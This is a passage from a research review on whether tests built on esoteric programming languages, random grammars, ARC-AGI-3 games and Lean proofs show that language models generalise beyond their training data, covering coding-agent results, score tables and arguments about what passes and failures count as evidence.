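When the researchers allowed generators again but required them to be written in a particular language, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. The advantage of using generators therefore doesn't depend on Python, although Rust seems to have suited Opus less well.

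To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers took away the agents' command line and any other tool that could run one. An agent with a command line can also write scripts that run dozens of tests at once or show what is in each memory cell, so part of the drop may come from weaker debugging. Letting the agents keep their command line but rejecting any generated code would separate the two effects. The drop is so large that generators probably account for much of it, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

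The agents still did far better under the ban than models had in March. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems directly, compared with at most 5 in EsoLang-Bench. With more attempts, a better guide and a record of its earlier work, the model could do much more than the earlier test suggested, even when writing in the unfamiliar language itself.

Sharma and colleagues write on the study's website that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents already solved these without a generator. This contradicts the paper, where they describe Opus's Whitespace generator and write that Whitespace programs have to come from a generator because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters. If the ban made little difference, the agents could write valid Whitespace directly, and an inability to learn its syntax didn't cause the score of 0 in March.

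### Advice and helper code

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether weaker agents would improve if they knew the strategy. In one group of runs, the agents got written advice, based on Opus's work, to use Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate decimal digits, carry when adding, and fix the generator instead of the generated code. In another group, they also got a small library of helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

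| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone barely helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, so the researchers conclude that these models mostly had trouble building the reusable code. This is convincing for Brainfuck, because the library handles the hard part of many of the problems, which is adding, storing and printing decimal numbers, and with it Sonnet matched Opus's score exactly. Haiku's results show that the library didn't make the problems trivial.

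Ready-made generator code can't explain GPT-5.4 mini's large improvement on Befunge-98, from 11 to 64. The only code the paper lists for that language is a simulator, which runs Befunge programs but doesn't write them, and the agents already had an interpreter. Perhaps a simulator inside the agent's own Python code made it easier to see where a program went wrong, but the study doesn't test this.

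Allowing more interpreter runs didn't help every agent. The researchers limited runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30, or set no limit. Opus improved with more runs on both languages, while Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98 and Haiku stayed near zero at every limit. Opus also solved more of the first 20 Brainfuck problems than Sonnet while writing fewer tokens, probably because a working library reduces the tokens needed for each later problem.

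### The gap between agents

The six agents' scores were within 6.6 percentage points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, but the gap between the highest and lowest was 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Sharma and colleagues argue that familiar tests hide real differences in ability. The ranking also changed, with Kimi ahead of GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified but last on the esoteric languages.

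However, a wide spread of scores doesn't by itself make a test more informative. The researchers acknowledge that success on one problem makes success on others more likely. An agent with a working decimal library can solve dozens of the 80 problems, and an agent without one fails nearly all of them, so one difference in ability can separate two agents by 50 problems or more. For example, a few files of helper code raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score from 15 to 80 per cent.

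SWE-Bench Verified is also atypical of familiar tests. The same six agents' scores spanned 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests practical command-line tasks, and 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6, which uses competitive programming problems. Haiku accounts for most of the LiveCodeBench range, as the other five agents all scored between 81 and 85 per cent.

### Rare languages and difficult languages

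Sharma and Chopra's original argument depends on the esoteric languages being rare. But most of them are also difficult by design, so either rarity or difficulty could explain low scores. The models' perfect scores in Python show that the algorithms are easy for them, but the same algorithms may still be hard to express in Brainfuck. Occasional errors also add up in long programs, as they did in RoboGrid, and Brainfuck programs can run to tens of thousands of characters.

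The repository counts don't predict the scores very well. The table compares the counts with the best score in EsoLang-Bench and with the average score of the six agents.

| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score without tools (%) | Average of six agents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 35.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 83.6 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
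| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 48.1 |

Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five languages, yet it was the hardest for the agents. Befunge-98 had the best scores without tools, although it has fewer repositories than Whitespace, where every model scored 0. The revised paper nevertheless classes Whitespace as the scarcer of the two. The repository counts are rough, since programmers don't have to tag their repositories, and some of those tagged "whitespace" may be tools for tidying up ordinary code.

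The languages' built-in commands explain the agents' results better than the scarcity of training data does. In Befunge-98, the five characters `&&+.@` read two numbers, add them, print the total (followed by a space) and stop. Doing the same in Brainfuck took Opus 24,500 characters. With so few languages, this comparison can't prove that difficulty matters more than scarcity, but it shows that we can't attribute the gap between Python and Brainfuck to scarcity alone.

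In the revised paper, Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve olympiad mathematics and some open research problems, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. But the tasks are difficult in different ways, and a model that can find a clever proof may still lose count of Brainfuck's memory cells. Sharma and Chopra also point out that models do well in less common practical languages such as Rust. However, Rust has variables, functions and far more training data than any of the esoteric languages, so this comparison can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of difficulty.

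They also point out that one of the authors wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that the problems are solvable, but the author could test and correct each program repeatedly. The agents in the June study worked under similar conditions, whereas a model in the March study had to write a complete program at once or with at most five rounds of feedback. At least one sample solution is also doubtful, because it assigns a value in Shakespeare with the line "You are 72", which the guide in the June study lists as invalid.

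To separate the effect of scarce training data from that of a language's difficulty, one could design a language as easy as Python but with entirely new keywords and syntax, and compare it with languages that are common but awkward to write. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving that scarcity is the cause would require a similar experiment, with an artificial language and control over how much of it a model sees in training. Sharma and colleagues also propose a newly built language as future work.

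### Scarce but not absent

The esoteric languages in these studies, unlike newly drawn random grammars, are public and 20 to 35 years old, with documentation, interpreters and sample programs online. Codex solved the "Hello World" problem in Brainfuck on its first attempt, which Sharma and Chopra describe as direct retrieval of a familiar pattern. People have also written compilers that turn other languages into Brainfuck, so even the idea of generating Brainfuck from Python may come from training data.

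A lack of commercial value does not guarantee that companies will avoid these languages. The languages are convenient for reinforcement learning because an interpreter can grade programs automatically, and a well-known benchmark gives companies a reason to improve their scores. Sharma and Chopra recognise that the protection offered by low commercial value weakens over time. They planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026 and more every six months.

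In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues no longer claim that the languages are strictly out-of-distribution. They now describe the languages as having much less public code than mainstream ones, and as a substitute for the private languages and file formats that agents encounter inside companies. This claim is more modest and better supported. It also fits the problems, which require familiar algorithms in a rarely used notation, so neither the language nor the kind of task is new.

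### Generators as generalisation or a way around the test

The June results leave open whether an agent that writes Python has learned to program in Brainfuck. One can argue that it has avoided the test, because it does most of its work in a language in which it is highly proficient, and its score falls by more than half when it has to write Brainfuck directly. On this view, the study shows how useful Python is but reveals little about whether a model's skill with algorithms carries over to an unfamiliar notation.

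Writing a Python program that generates Brainfuck still requires understanding Brainfuck. Each Python function has to produce code that behaves as intended, including when a cell reaches 0 or passes 255. Python can't check this, so the agent has to find mistakes by running the generated code. Writing the generator also takes more than running a textbook parser on RELIC's random grammars would, because Opus had to design its own library around Brainfuck's commands. Human programmers who needed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck would probably write a generator too.

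Sharma and colleagues take this view. They understand generalisation by an agent as "reorganizing an unfamiliar problem into a form the agent can solve", and they see building and debugging the necessary tools as the important skill. The weaker agents also had Python and written advice to use it but couldn't make it work, which supports the idea that this is a real skill.

The score with tools is the relevant one for a company deciding whether an agent can write working code in its private language, because a generator is a perfectly good solution for that purpose. The runs without generators are more relevant to research on whether the model itself can carry out an algorithm in a strange notation. In those runs, each agent solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems.

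Neither reading supports the original claim that low scores exposed memorisation. If success in these languages requires genuine reasoning, as Sharma and Chopra first argued, then GPT-5.4's 99.7 per cent is strong evidence that it reasons. If that score doesn't count because of the generators, then success doesn't require reasoning, and the benchmark never separated reasoning from memorisation as cleanly as they hoped.

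## Whether these tests measure out-of-distribution generalisation

The researchers who designed the esoteric-language tests stopped claiming that their languages were strictly out-of-distribution. Researchers who invent their languages can make a stronger claim, but they disagree about what it should be. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) describes the languages of its three-state machines as "wholly unseen". Petty and colleagues are less consistent about RELIC, their test with random grammars. They suggest at one point that models may find it hard because "the task itself is out-of-distribution", and at another that models may already know both the task and its standard solutions.

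The table compares the main tests. "New" can mean a new string, language, kind of task or length, as set out at the start.

| Test | Training data known? | What is new | Rules | Tools | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mészáros and colleagues: impossible prompts | yes | string | inferred | no | Transformer keeps the remaining rule in 7 to 98% of cases, depending on the language |
| Zhao and colleagues: letter puzzles | yes, for models trained from scratch | string, length, or language (if a pair of operations counts as one) | inferred | no | close to 0% on most new pairs |
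| Petty and colleagues: random grammars | no | language | stated | no | best model 70%, guessing 50% |
| Li and colleagues: robot programs | no | language | stated | no | best model 100% valid with a free choice of program, 68.5% with detailed instructions |
| Gupta and colleagues: three-state machines | no | language, probably | inferred | no | most models below a simple lookup program |
| de Wynter: nine formal tasks | no | string, usually length | mostly inferred | no | small average drop far from the examples |
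| Zimmerman and colleagues: translation into digits | no | language | stated | no | at least 4 exact answers in 50 from the best model |
| Liu and colleagues: Camlang | no | language | stated | file search in some runs | GPT-5 47%, one human 87% |
| Khouja and colleagues: respelled puzzles | no | strings, in a disguised real language | inferred | no | best model 48% |
| Sharma and Chopra: esoteric languages | no | nothing strictly new, but the languages are rare | stated | interpreter feedback in some runs | at most 11% |
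| Sharma and colleagues: the same with coding agents | no | as above | stated | yes | best agent 99.7% |

Researchers know the training data only for models they trained themselves, which are small or narrow. In the tests of commercial models, most of the languages are new or rare, but none of the tests uses a kind of task that can be shown to be new. Much of the disagreement about whether to call these tests "out-of-distribution" comes from this combination.

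### Yes, because the language is new

A randomly drawn grammar is unlikely to appear in any training text. The right answers depend on the grammar's rules, so a model that reliably answers correctly, on questions that have no shortcuts, must be using those rules. That seems to be enough for generalisation, since a person who can apply any rulebook on first reading has learned something more general than the contents of particular rulebooks.

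The blog post *Numberwang* argues that much earlier research fails to separate reasoning from drawing on training data. In a pilot, the researchers asked 11 models to discover hidden rules about lists of integers, such as that the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. They suspected that some of the rules were in the training data, and a variant of the well-known hailstone sequence was easier for the models than they had expected. For the full experiment, they planned to use randomly generated worlds with invented names, in which "splorficating" a "zorple" might double its "zibblosity". They describe these worlds as "clearly out-of-distribution".

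Drawing a machine at random guarantees that it is new to the model only if the set is large enough, and the set of three-state machines is too small. Gupta and colleagues note that larger machines would solve the problem. With ten states and three letters there are more than 10²⁶ machines, far more than the number of words in any training set. But if the model has to infer the rules, a larger set makes the answers less certain. The 29 outputs in each prompt can form at most 2²⁹, or about 540 million, different sequences, too few to identify one machine among 10²⁶. Tests that state the rules avoid this trade-off, so they are the most likely to combine a new language with definite answers.

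### No, because models practise following rules

The sum of two random twenty-digit numbers is also almost certainly absent from the training data, yet few people would call it out-of-distribution for a model trained on addition. On this view, a random grammar is likewise a new instance of a familiar task. The test example is the whole prompt, including the instruction to apply the given rules, and companies train models heavily on prompts of that kind. Petty and colleagues come closest to this position when they discuss their test's limitations, writing that success would show that models can apply known solutions to new instances, not that they can develop new solutions.

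Research on in-context learning makes the idea more precise by treating training as a sample from a distribution of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small Transformers on tasks that each consist of a hidden list of ten weights, w. The prompt contains up to 50 inputs x, each a list of ten numbers, with their answers:

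y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

To predict the answer for another input, the model has to work out the weights from the examples. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained the model only on tasks from a cap of the sphere, within a certain angle of a fixed pole.

A new task is out-of-distribution only if it comes from outside the cap used in training. Models trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well on both. Adding random noise to the answers raised this threshold to about 135 degrees.

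The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of a sphere in ten dimensions. The models that generalised fully had trained on nearly the whole range of tasks. But models trained on a cap of 45 degrees, which covers less than 1 per cent of the sphere, already had some success outside it. An ideal statistician who knew that all tasks came from the cap would never guess weights outside it, so the models generalised because they did not fit the training distribution perfectly. Inductive bias explains this, as it does for the prompts that no training string begins with.

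Variety in training also seems to help only with related tasks. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) proves that, for a similar family of problems, models generalise if the training tasks are diverse enough relative to the test tasks. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), increasing the number of training tasks to as many as a million linear tasks like those above did not improve models' performance on quadratic functions or small neural networks.

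If random grammars fall within the range of tasks that a commercial model has trained on, a high score requires only generalisation within that range. Nobody outside the companies knows how far that range extends. The same argument could also be used to dismiss any prompt-based test, since every prompt contains some kind of instruction and one could call all of them in-distribution. Goddard and colleagues mention the idea of training on data so broad that nothing is out-of-distribution, and answer that there will always be new tasks.

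The "no" answer is testable only if it predicts where models will start to fail. For example, it should predict that models do better at deciding whether a grammar generates a string than at finding the smallest change to the grammar that would exclude the string, even when the two problems need equal amounts of computation, because only the first is a textbook exercise.

### Only by degrees

For a model trained on much of the web, hardly any input has a probability of exactly zero, so a strict boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is of little use. Measuring how far a test is from the training data seems more sensible. Several groups do this in different ways. Sharma and Chopra use the number of public code repositories in a language. De Wynter uses the largest change in the probabilities that generate the strings, relative to the examples in the prompt.

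Zhao and colleagues rank tests by how much of the task is new. On their letter puzzles, the share of exactly correct answers fell to almost zero when the pair of operations was new. Edit distance, a measure of how many characters must change to correct the output, rose more gradually, from 0 on familiar pairs to 0.13 on new combinations of known operations, 0.17 when one operation was new and 0.30 when both were. Total variation distance can't explain this rise, because it is at its maximum in all three unfamiliar cases.

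Suresh and colleagues look for distance inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list. Unusual inputs should need more concepts, or rarer ones, and the description should fit less well. Their score combines these signs:

score = (error of the description) / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

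Here s is a typical error, zᵢ is how strongly concept i is active, and pᵢ is how often it is active on the autoencoder's training examples. A concept active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1 per cent of the time adds about 4.6 per unit of strength.

In a small model trained on children's stories without typing errors, putting an error in every word raised the number of active concepts by nearly 30 per cent. The rise was close to linear, which supports the idea of a continuum. In Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 5 per cent of the words lowered accuracy on a standard exam benchmark from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. More errors also activated more concepts in this model.

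But typing errors are common on the web, so Llama must have seen many of them. The score seems to measure how unusual an input is for the model, not whether it was absent from the training data. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so the researchers could measure how errors affected OpenAI's models only through the models' answers.

These measures of distance can give different results. If distance is measured by counting exact copies, a random grammar is as far as possible from any known grammar, but the prompt that contains it may closely resemble a homework question. The number of repositories didn't predict the coding agents' scores well. A measure of distance is useful if it predicts failure better than difficulty alone does and researchers can calculate it without looking at the scores. Otherwise, the claim that models fail far from their training data could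 become true by definition.

### Undecidable while the training data are secret

Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on how its distribution compares with that of the training data, which is secret for commercial models. Strictly, then, nobody outside the companies can establish that any test of these models is out-of-distribution. None of these researchers goes quite that far, but several accept the premise. Suresh and colleagues began with a toy model because of a similar difficulty, and Mészáros and colleagues write that for complex real-world data even the definition "is not obvious". Sharma and Chopra reply that public evidence of scarcity has to substitute for access to the training data.

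When closed models' training data is secret, one option is to study open models and extend the result to closed ones. *OODBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that process images and text, estimates how much open models' training data overlaps with a set of unusual images. It states with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of open models have an overlap of no more than 5 per cent, and uses this as a premise in its argument about closed models. The extension is the weak point, because companies with closed models may buy or generate data that open developers don't have.

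Secrecy about training data mainly makes it harder to show that the kind of task is new, since drawing a grammar at random is enough to show that the grammar is new. Complete access to the data wouldn't settle the question, because someone would still have to decide which exercises are similar enough to count as the same kind of task.

The four answers therefore conflict less than they appear to. The languages in the best tests are new, the kind of task is probably familiar, and the distance between the two is uncertain. "Generalisation to new languages within a familiar kind of task" describes most of these tests better than "out-of-distribution generalisation" does. A particular score may not be evidence even of that if the model could have got it another way.

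### What a pass counts against

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Zimmerman and colleagues warn that "benchmark success can come without construct validity", because the same output can result from different processes. Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change one's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the model follows the rules) / P(result if the rival explanation is true)

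If the rival explanation predicts the result as strongly as rule-following does, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. A pass is therefore evidence of rule-following only to the extent that the rival explanation predicted failure.

A model that always applies the rules correctly gets every Yes/No question right, while a model that guesses gets half of them right on average. One right answer therefore only doubles the odds that a model is applying the rules rather than guessing. Ten right answers in a row multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

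The same ten answers can give almost no evidence against a shortcut, such as rejecting only the strings that contain "ba" in a test on aⁿbⁿ. With five valid strings and five random invalid six-letter strings, this shortcut gets a perfect score about 61 per cent of the time. A perfect score therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses the rule rather than the shortcut by only about 1.65. If the five invalid strings were near misses such as aaabb, a perfect score would rule the shortcut out.

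A model's score may also reflect a preference for one answer rather than generalisation. For example, gpt-4.1-mini said Yes to nearly all of RELIC's longest strings, but giving valid and invalid strings equal weight keeps such a model from scoring well on them. Petty and colleagues also had to correct for length, because their valid and invalid strings were not equally common at every length, and a model could have raised its score by judging strings by their length. Neither correction removes shortcuts that depend on which symbols a string contains.

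A model is much less likely to guess the right answer when the answer is long and must be exact. Zimmerman and colleagues also chose rules for which following familiar text patterns would give the wrong output, so models should have failed if they relied only on surface patterns.

However, an exact translation into digits isn't evidence against the view that companies have trained models to follow instructions, because that view also predicts success. Zimmerman and colleagues don't regard such training as a competing explanation, because they argue that following a sufficiently new instruction requires some representation of what it means. Their position is reasonable if the question is whether models use meaning, but training is still a competing explanation if the question is whether models can go beyond the kinds of task they have practised.

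People with rival explanations also have to commit to predictions in advance. If someone explains every failure as a lack of reasoning and every success as a sign of hidden training data, no score can count against their theory. *Numberwang* asks readers to predict the outcome of its full experiment, and to say whether a different outcome would change their minds and, if not, how to improve the experiment. Its pilot shows why this is useful. The best model found 4 of the 10 rules and the average was about 1, a result that *Numberwang* itself calls ambiguous.

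### What a failure counts against

A failure counts against rule-following only if a model that follows the rules would probably have passed. Suppose a test gives models too few steps to finish most of the problems, and a model that follows the rules fails 90 per cent of the time, while a model that does not follow them fails 95 per cent of the time (these figures are invented). A failure then multiplies the odds that the model doesn't follow the rules by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely, one failure raises the probability that the model doesn't follow the rules from 50 to 51.4 per cent, and ten independent failures raise it only to 63 per cent.

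A pass on the same test would be more informative than a failure. The rule-follower passes 10 per cent of the time and the other model 5 per cent, so one pass doubles the odds in favour of rule-following. If there were enough steps for the rule-follower to fail only 5 per cent of the time, while the other model still failed 95 per cent of the time, one failure would multiply the odds against rule-following by 19. The probability that the model does not follow the rule would rise from 50 to 95 per cent.

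Small errors have a similar effect to a shortage of steps. The blog post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model with a 5 per cent failure rate per step will fail a task requiring 15 correct steps more often than not.

The answer key may also depend on information that the model was not given. Telling GPT-5 what kind of rule to look for raised its score on the output task with three-state machines from 83.6 to 96.7 per cent. On the completion task, the wording mattered as much as the information. With written reasoning and no description of the rule, GPT-5 scored 75.1 per cent. It scored 66.0 per cent when the prompt described a three-state automaton in technical terms, and 87.5 per cent when it described the same structure as a house with three rooms. There were only 30 machines, but chance does not easily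 explain such a large gap between the two descriptions. A researcher who had tried only the technical description would have considerably underestimated the model.

Rewording a test to prevent models from relying on familiar examples can make it unfair in other ways. Researchers did this with a set of puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* first treated the resulting failures as evidence against general reasoning, but also objected to the new wording. In one version an object could "feast" another object, which is ungrammatical in English, and in another the names were long random strings that people would also find nearly incomprehensible. OpenAI's o1-preview later did much better on both the original and the reworded puzzles, so the earlier failures hadn't revealed a permanent limit.

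The same post suggests that models shouldn't be marked down for failing at generalisations that are out-of-distribution for people. Its example is seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard to play in one's head. This is a sensible standard for comparing models with people, but it doesn't show that a model that fails was applying the rules, since people who fail at the game may be guessing too.

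The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the number of mistakes, as with the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues planted. If a model follows the rule but runs out of steps, there is no reason to expect it to give the particular wrong answer that a shortcut would produce.

### Controls that make a result informative

Running the same task in a familiar language shows whether the problems are too hard. Sharma and Chopra's Python and JavaScript runs rule out a lack of suitable algorithms and most faults in the test cases as causes of failure. But they can't show how much of the failure comes from the esoteric languages being unfamiliar and how much from their being difficult.

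The two versions therefore need to be equally difficult, and belonging to the same formal class doesn't guarantee that. In de Wynter's study, average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 percentage points. It is safer to change one thing at a time, as Li and colleagues did when they replaced only the keywords in the robot test.

Researchers also need to allow enough steps for a correct method to finish, then check that allowing more doesn't raise the score. They can also use repeated attempts to check whether a model failed only through bad luck. Sharma and Chopra generated eight programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any worked. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose only from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent, so bad luck explains little of its failure. But later results from the coding agents showed that eight attempts without testing are no substitute for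 being able to find and correct a mistake.

Testing people on the same tasks shows whether the instructions are clear and the expected answers are reasonable, provided they get the same information as the models. *Numberwang* mentions that only about 20 per cent of people solved a similar problem set by the psychologist Peter Wason, but his participants saw a deliberately misleading example and the models didn't. Khouja and colleagues' randomised trial of respelled puzzles is a much better comparison, because it measured how much the respelling alone lowered human scores.

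Reading a model's reasoning can reveal right answers reached for bad reasons and wrong answers caused by one slip in a good method, but only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Petty and colleagues think the risk of misleading reasoning is low in RELIC. They argue that it mostly occurs when something in the training or the prompt pushes a model towards a particular answer, and their prompts contain no solved examples that could do so. This is plausible, but the models' preferences for Yes or No could be a source of bias that doesn't depend on the prompt. Altering the written steps, as in Zhong's experiments, is a stronger check.

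Runs with and without tools are most informative together. If a model fails only without tools, it probably understands the rules but can't apply them reliably over many steps. If it also fails with tools, it is more likely to have misunderstood the rules.

None of the tests in the table has all of these controls, but researchers could add most of them to RELIC without much extra work. They could pair a familiar grammar, such as one for arithmetic expressions, with random grammars of the same size. They would choose strings that take a standard parser about the same number of steps, use invalid strings that are almost valid, and run each model with and without an interpreter. If accuracy without tools fell at the same string length for both kinds of grammar, the amount of computation would be the likely cause. If it fell at much shorter lengths for the random grammars, the evidence that unfamiliarity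 is the cause would be much stronger than it is now.

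## How far the results carry over to frontier systems

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player has to discover. As coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87 per cent of the problems in four esoteric programming languages, and GPT-5.4 solved almost 100 per cent. Both tests involve unfamiliar rules, but the scores differ so widely that a model's score on one such test is a poor guide to its score on another. Results from toy languages are even harder to apply to frontier systems, because many of the models tested on them were small, most are now old, and most had no tools.

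### Model size and training

If a small model learns a rule from known data, then that kind of architecture and training can produce the rule, and a larger model of the same design can represent it too. A small model's failure is weaker evidence about frontier models, which differ in the variety of their training as well as in size. The letter-puzzle failures persisted in models with billions of parameters, but their training on the puzzles was equally narrow, so the result doesn't show whether more varied training would help.

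Model size can matter less than expected. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles about coloured grids. The previous year's winner scored 24 per cent with a model about fifty times larger. The two scores come from different test sets, so they are only roughly comparable.

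Some theoretical results apply to models of any size. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits n training examples. If the true rule takes k bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on the training distribution ≤ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.7 per cent. A model that can express a million times as many rules needs only about 20 more bits to specify one, so the guarantee hardly changes. But the guarantee covers only the training distribution. If a shortcut fits the training data and is shorter than the true rule, the learner will learn the shortcut. More varied data can prevent this by including cases where the shortcut fails, but a larger model can't.

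### The age of the models

RELIC's results on random grammars were more than a year old when a journal published them. Less time than that passed between ARC-AGI-3's launch and a perfect score on it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation writes that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it, so the figure does not show that a typical person can complete them all.

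The score depends on the number of actions:

score for a level = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the model)²

The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15, gives later levels more weight and stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4 per cent. If it completed only the first of five levels in each game at that pace, it would score 0.27 per cent. The March scores are therefore compatible with some slow progress on the easiest levels, but not with much success beyond them.

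| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in November.

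The foundation's paper on the games said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". Games are much narrower than innovation, but within six months GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. A failure on unfamiliar rules is therefore evidence only about the models of that time, while a success permanently refutes the claim that language models can't do the task.

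It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games. The foundation keeps the test games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones, but it acknowledges that developers could train on many artificial lookalikes. It suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 solved one of them, its reasoning used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key open question is how robustly it can build models of new environments.

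### Tools and memory

The two setups in the table differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), these changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to the model itself. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the adapted setup, while no frontier model had got past the first level with the standard one.

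*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change in the description, observations or available actions as a new environment, even when the underlying task stays the same. The case for treating a change of memory the same way is strong. The score of 70.3 per cent is then the right one for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions, and the score of 100 per cent for judging what it can do with memory suited to it.

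Software built for particular games may help with one set of rules but not another. One such system raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in different general-purpose agent software, the models' scores in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were similar.

The esoteric-language results already showed that failure without tools is weak evidence of how an agent would do with them. Success without tools carries over better, since an agent that can follow the rules unaided can usually ignore tools it doesn't need. Failure with suitable tools and plenty of attempts is stronger evidence of a limitation.

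Both the open and the commercial systems that did well on ARC-AGI-3 kept explicit records of rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses with a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The agents used an open model, ran on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and, according to ARC Prize, developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game. The model invented this notation because it was useful, whereas researchers supply the formal language in toy-language tests.

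### Long proofs with a checker

Lean is a formal language for mathematics, with a program that checks every step of a proof. For example, if `hp` is a proof of statement p and `hq` is a proof of statement q, then `⟨hp, hq⟩` proves "p and q". The checker rejects `⟨hq, hp⟩` for the same statement, because the first item has to prove p.

AI systems now produce long proofs that pass this check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. These results show that systems built on language models can follow exact rules through a long argument.

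Results obtained with a checker don't show that the models rarely make mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a proof has 10,000 steps. Without a checker, the chance of a flawless proof is less than one in 10⁴³. If a checker points out each wrong step and the model tries again, it finishes the proof in about 10,100 attempts, 1 per cent more than a perfect model would need. Real mistakes are not this independent or easy to repair, but the calculation shows how a checker can let an error-prone model complete a long proof with little extra work. An interpreter can help a model in the same way with programs in Brainfuck.

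Models also train on Lean, so a new theorem is a new string in a familiar language. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. Lean meets both conditions, whereas a new random grammar with a parser provides the feedback but meets the knowledge condition only in part. One could separate the two conditions by giving models an invented notation for Lean and using a program to translate it back for the checker. This would change the language while keeping the logic and feedback the same.

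### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam measures how reliably models answer easy questions without tools. It has 136 families of four similar questions, some with images, and Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8 per cent on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all sixteen answers right when each of a family's four questions is asked four times.

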